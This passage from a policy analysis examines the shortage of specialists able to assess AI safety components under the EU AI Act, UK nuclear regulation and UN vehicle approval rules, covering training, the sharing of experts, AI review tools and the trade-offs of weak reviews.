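The Omnibus also reduces the work by narrowing the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as performing a safety function, and the provider determines the system's intended purpose. The truck's pedestrian detector would still be a safety component, but the supplier of the language model that schedules the yard's repair crews could argue that its product only saves time, even though a bad schedule could send a crew into a live lane.

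The truck's maker can't count on the delay in any case. The Machinery Regulation still requires a notified body from January 2027.

### Notified bodies and their specialists

*Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported that Team-NB, the association of Europe's notified bodies for medical devices, expected a shortage of notified bodies to "massively hinder" the AI Act and delay new products. Team-NB also worried about the cost of specialists, because very detailed qualification rules would force each body to employ a large staff. It asked the Commission to build on the designations its members already held and to consider compensating them for rising costs.

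Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, so its warning isn't neutral. They already certify medical devices that contain AI, so those devices will still be reviewed during the delay to the AI Act, though not yet against the Act's additional requirements.

A count of notified bodies can also overstate the number of separate expert teams. Team-NB's *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) includes two bodies named DEKRA, two named DNV and two named Eurofins. If sister companies share one machine-learning specialist, counting each company separately counts that specialist more than once.

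The Omnibus gave Team-NB much of what it wanted. A body can now make a single application under the AI Act and a product law that has a suitable procedure. Under certain conditions, bodies can also rely on an existing product designation until 27 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in those products apply. A body that hasn't obtained its new designation by then would presumably have to stop, just as manufacturers were hurrying to meet the August deadline.

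Designation depends on governments too. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies. The European Commission plans guidelines on the competences that assessment bodies need, which should help make up for the lack of a topic list in Article 31. Until the guidelines appear, a body hiring its first test statistician has to guess what the authority will accept.

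### Nuclear regulation in Britain

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) started earlier and has relied heavily on a contractor. In ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), the consultancy Adelard concluded that the regulator's safety principles were strong but inspectors would need new interpretation and reasoning to apply the accompanying guidance to machine learning. Adelard urged ONR to actively help build the industry's capability.

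Five years later, in its 2026 report, Adelard returned to the subject of competence and listed six kinds of knowledge that operators of AI systems need: digital technology, computing, AI and data, language, ethics, and the nuclear task itself. The last is the most demanding, because operators who take responsibility for an AI system's output should, in a sense, be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. Adelard still lists defining these competences as a subject for further research.

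The list is for people who use AI in nuclear plants, not for the inspectors who judge the safety case. But an inspector has to decide whether the operators are competent, and can't do that confidently while the criteria are unsettled.

Britain's nuclear industry has a safer default than the AI Act. An operator must show that an AI system's benefits outweigh its risks and that it has reduced those risks as far as reasonably practicable. Adelard expects that AI will not be an option in some highly critical uses. If nobody can make or judge the case for using AI, the plant keeps using its existing equipment. The operator then loses some efficiency because of the shortage of expertise, whereas in the EU such a shortage has led legislators to postpone the requirement.

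### Vehicle approval

Vehicle authorities have long experience of reviewing products in large numbers. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a UN report on a shared database with about 153,300 approvals from 23 authorities, an average of nearly 6,700 each. A small group of authorities can therefore do a great deal of routine work, but the figures don't measure how many of their assessors could judge a neural network.

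The UN bodies are still working on that question. A recent workshop on replacing physical tests with simulations left several issues unresolved, including the qualifications of authorities and technical services. A separate group plans to submit a reference document on AI in June 2027, about five months after Regulation 185 is expected to take effect.

| Reviewers | Known size | How they fill gaps | What happens if they can't |
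|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 to 40 people in its safety unit | Outside evaluators and a scientific panel | A company may release a model without outside evaluation if its search finds nobody suitable |
| Notified bodies for medical devices | Bodies in many countries, some of them sister companies | Hiring, contractors and existing designations | Manufacturers wait, and legislators have delayed the rules |
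| UK nuclear regulator | One national body | Contracted research and work with foreign regulators | The operator does without the AI system |
| Vehicle authorities | 23 that have uploaded approvals to the UN database | Technical services and comments from other authorities | Other countries must still accept a weak approval |

### What a course can teach

A safety engineer can learn in a day to ask some useful questions about machine learning, such as how many separate drives the test frames came from. The answers are usually numbers or records that she can check.

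The NHS courses built around AMLAS are a good example of this approach, though York did not report testing whether attendees found more faults afterwards. In the *BMJ* trial, which did test this, short training helped only a little, so a course is unlikely to replace a statistician.

Noticing an unexpected problem probably takes much longer to learn. Adelard distinguishes detecting an error from first suspecting that something may be wrong, and thinks the suspicion depends greatly on experience. It was writing about people who supervise AI systems, but an assessor reading a plausible 300-page safety case is in a similar position. Someone who has trained networks and wrongly trusted her own test scores will become suspicious sooner.

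ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifying AI management systems, similarly separates technical experience from audit training, requiring years of the first but only 24 hours of the second. A machine-learning engineer could therefore become eligible after a few days of training, while the yard manager would first need years of technical work. The engineer looks quicker to train only because the standard concerns audits of management systems. Judging the truck also requires hazard analysis. A few weeks of exercises would probably help the engineer with the method, but learning what repair crews do when they are behind schedule takes time in yards.

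Trainees also need supervisors. Suppose a country has 20 people who can properly assess a learned component, each can supervise one trainee at a time, and a trainee needs two years of real cases. If 10% of the experienced assessors leave each year and every trainee stays, the country has about 36 assessors after two years (20 × 0.9² + 20) and 66 after four. The EU's rules for AI in products start to apply in 20 months, before the first trainees would finish.

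Practice cases could shorten this. In 2023 the nuclear regulator co-funded a "regulatory sandbox", where regulators and developers try out a new technology before anyone seeks approval for it. Adelard wrote example safety, security and environmental cases for the project and identified the parts that were hard to justify. Inspectors can make mistakes on an example without hurting anyone. Each EU country must have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline (FPF, 2026). These sandboxes exist mainly to help companies, but a government could send trainee assessors to work in them a year before the product rules apply.

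The EU's AI Act originally required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI. The Omnibus relaxed this duty because legislators considered it unsuitable for some companies and a burden on small ones. Companies now only have to take measures that support such understanding.

### Sharing the people who exist

The number of trucks one specialist can help assess depends on how the work is divided. Suppose a test statistician works 200 days a year. If she had to be qualified in everything and assess each truck alone, at ten days a truck, she could assess 20. On the four-person team, she spends three days per truck on her own claims and two on joint discussion, so she could cover 40. If safety generalists sent her only the claims that depend on data, at two days a truck, she could cover 100, but she would miss the joint discussions, which help to reveal problems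 between specialisms.

Regulators can share experts. National authorities can call on the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and the Omnibus sets any fees at the level the Commission pays, so that small countries don't pay more. This would work well for occasional hard questions, but if all 27 countries needed the same expert on test data in the summer of 2028, some would have to wait.

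Germany plans to concentrate its market surveillance of AI in the Federal Network Agency. *KI-MIG*, by the German association of testing companies (TÜV-Verband), welcomes this plan and calls for a rapid build-up of capable oversight. A single agency can keep a few specialists busy all year, which several smaller agencies might not manage, but its specialists will know less about each industry.

The UN's vehicle authorities have a less demanding arrangement for cybersecurity. An authority must upload information to the shared database at least 14 days before granting a first approval, and other authorities then have 14 days to comment. The authority repeats this whenever the assessment methods or criteria change. The same procedure could cover machine learning, and a country with one good statistician could then help improve methods elsewhere. But two weeks is short, comments are optional,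 and a lack of comments may only mean that nobody had time to read the file.

Secondments would give assessors practice that a course can't. An assessor could spend a year with a developer's test team, or one of the developer's engineers could work for the regulator. The "embedded" evaluators that the AI Office is considering would gain similar experience. Both arrangements carry the risk that assessors become loyal to the company. Sending a truck assessor to a company that makes medical software would reduce this risk, and the experience would still be useful because leaked test data look much the same in both industries.

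Contractors are quicker to find, but whoever hires them must be able to judge their work. British nuclear regulators call this being an "intelligent customer". Hiring contractors also doesn't create new experts. Adelard wrote the nuclear regulator's reports of 2021 and 2026 and worked on its sandbox. Robin Bloomfield, who led the work on Adelard's defence templates, also helped to review DeepMind's safety case. It is good that experienced people do this work, but a blind spot in one small group could affect nuclear plants, military systems and language models.

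### AI tools for reviewers

Notified bodies have started to use AI themselves. *AI for conformity assessments*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), describes a panel on the subject at a conference in Barcelona in November 2026. RAPS's *Experts* reports that speakers at the same conference said specialised tools could save companies time and money on regulatory work for medical devices, but that the tools ultimately rely on subject experts being in control. These are opinions from practitioners, some of whom may sell such tools, and they don't measure how many faults a reviewer finds.

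A tool could plausibly save the statistician a lot of reading. If it halved her three days of individual work on each truck, she would need 3.5 days instead of five and could cover 57 trucks a year instead of 40. She would also need to check the tool. Another panel, in RAPS's *AI in regulatory*, advised regulatory professionals to validate their AI tools and to keep looking for problems as long as the tools are in use. If this checking took her 20 days a year, she could still cover 51 trucks.

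The gain is more doubtful for a team without a statistician. Anyone can easily confirm some results. If a program finds 4,000 pairs of nearly identical images across the training and test sets, the yard manager can open a few pairs and see the same worker in front of the same container. But if a language model's output is that the test data adequately represent the yard, she can't tell whether it is wrong. The model may well be right, and may even detect faults that a tired specialist would miss. Adelard warns that a wrong but highly plausible output is hard to recognise.

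A developer may use a model to draft the safety case, and an assessor may use the same model to review it. Both could then miss the same problem. The assessor should at least ask which model the developer used, and write down her own doubts before reading the model's list.

Over several years, the tools could make the shortage worse. Adelard is concerned that people who rely too much on an AI system will lose their skills. Junior assessors traditionally learn by doing the routine reading, which is what an assessment company would automate first. The panel in RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* urged regulatory professionals to learn more about AI and warned them against relying on it too much. A company could follow this advice by having trainees review some cases without the tools and comparing the results.

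### A weak review or none

Critics of strict requirements fear that good products will wait for years, or that a few large firms will do all the reviews. Supporters answer that an incompetent review does more harm than it seems to, because people trust the certificate.

In a hypothetical example, 100 new products a year need a review and 20 have a serious fault. There are enough specialists to review 40 products, chosen at random, and they catch 70% of the faulty ones they review. Reviewers without machine-learning knowledge catch 10%.

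| Rule for the other 60 products | Faulty products in service | Sound products kept waiting |
|---|---|---|
| They wait for a specialist | 2.4 | 48 |
| Anyone may review them | 13.2 | 0 |
| They need no review | 14.4 | 0 |

Twelve of the 60 products are faulty, and weak reviews would stop only 1.2 of them, letting 10.8 pass. Weak reviews could even do more harm than no review, because buyers might take fewer precautions with a certified product. A yard that buys a truck without a certificate, for example, might keep its fence and its speed limit. If such caution made half of the 12 faulty products harmless, six dangerous ones would be left, fewer than the 10.8 that would pass a weak review.

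The critics are right, however, that waiting does harm, because some of the 48 sound products would replace something more dangerous, such as a lorry driver at the end of a double shift. They are also right that strict rules favour large firms, which have enough work for a full-time statistician. But they tend to overlook one advantage of long queues. An assessor who is booked for two years can turn a client away, while one who needs the next contract may not insist on an unwelcome finding.

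A regulator could also apply different rules among the 60. It could let generalists approve trucks that rely on a fence and gate switches, rather than the network, to protect workers. A maker that wanted to remove the fence would have to wait for a specialist, but could meanwhile run its trucks behind the fence.
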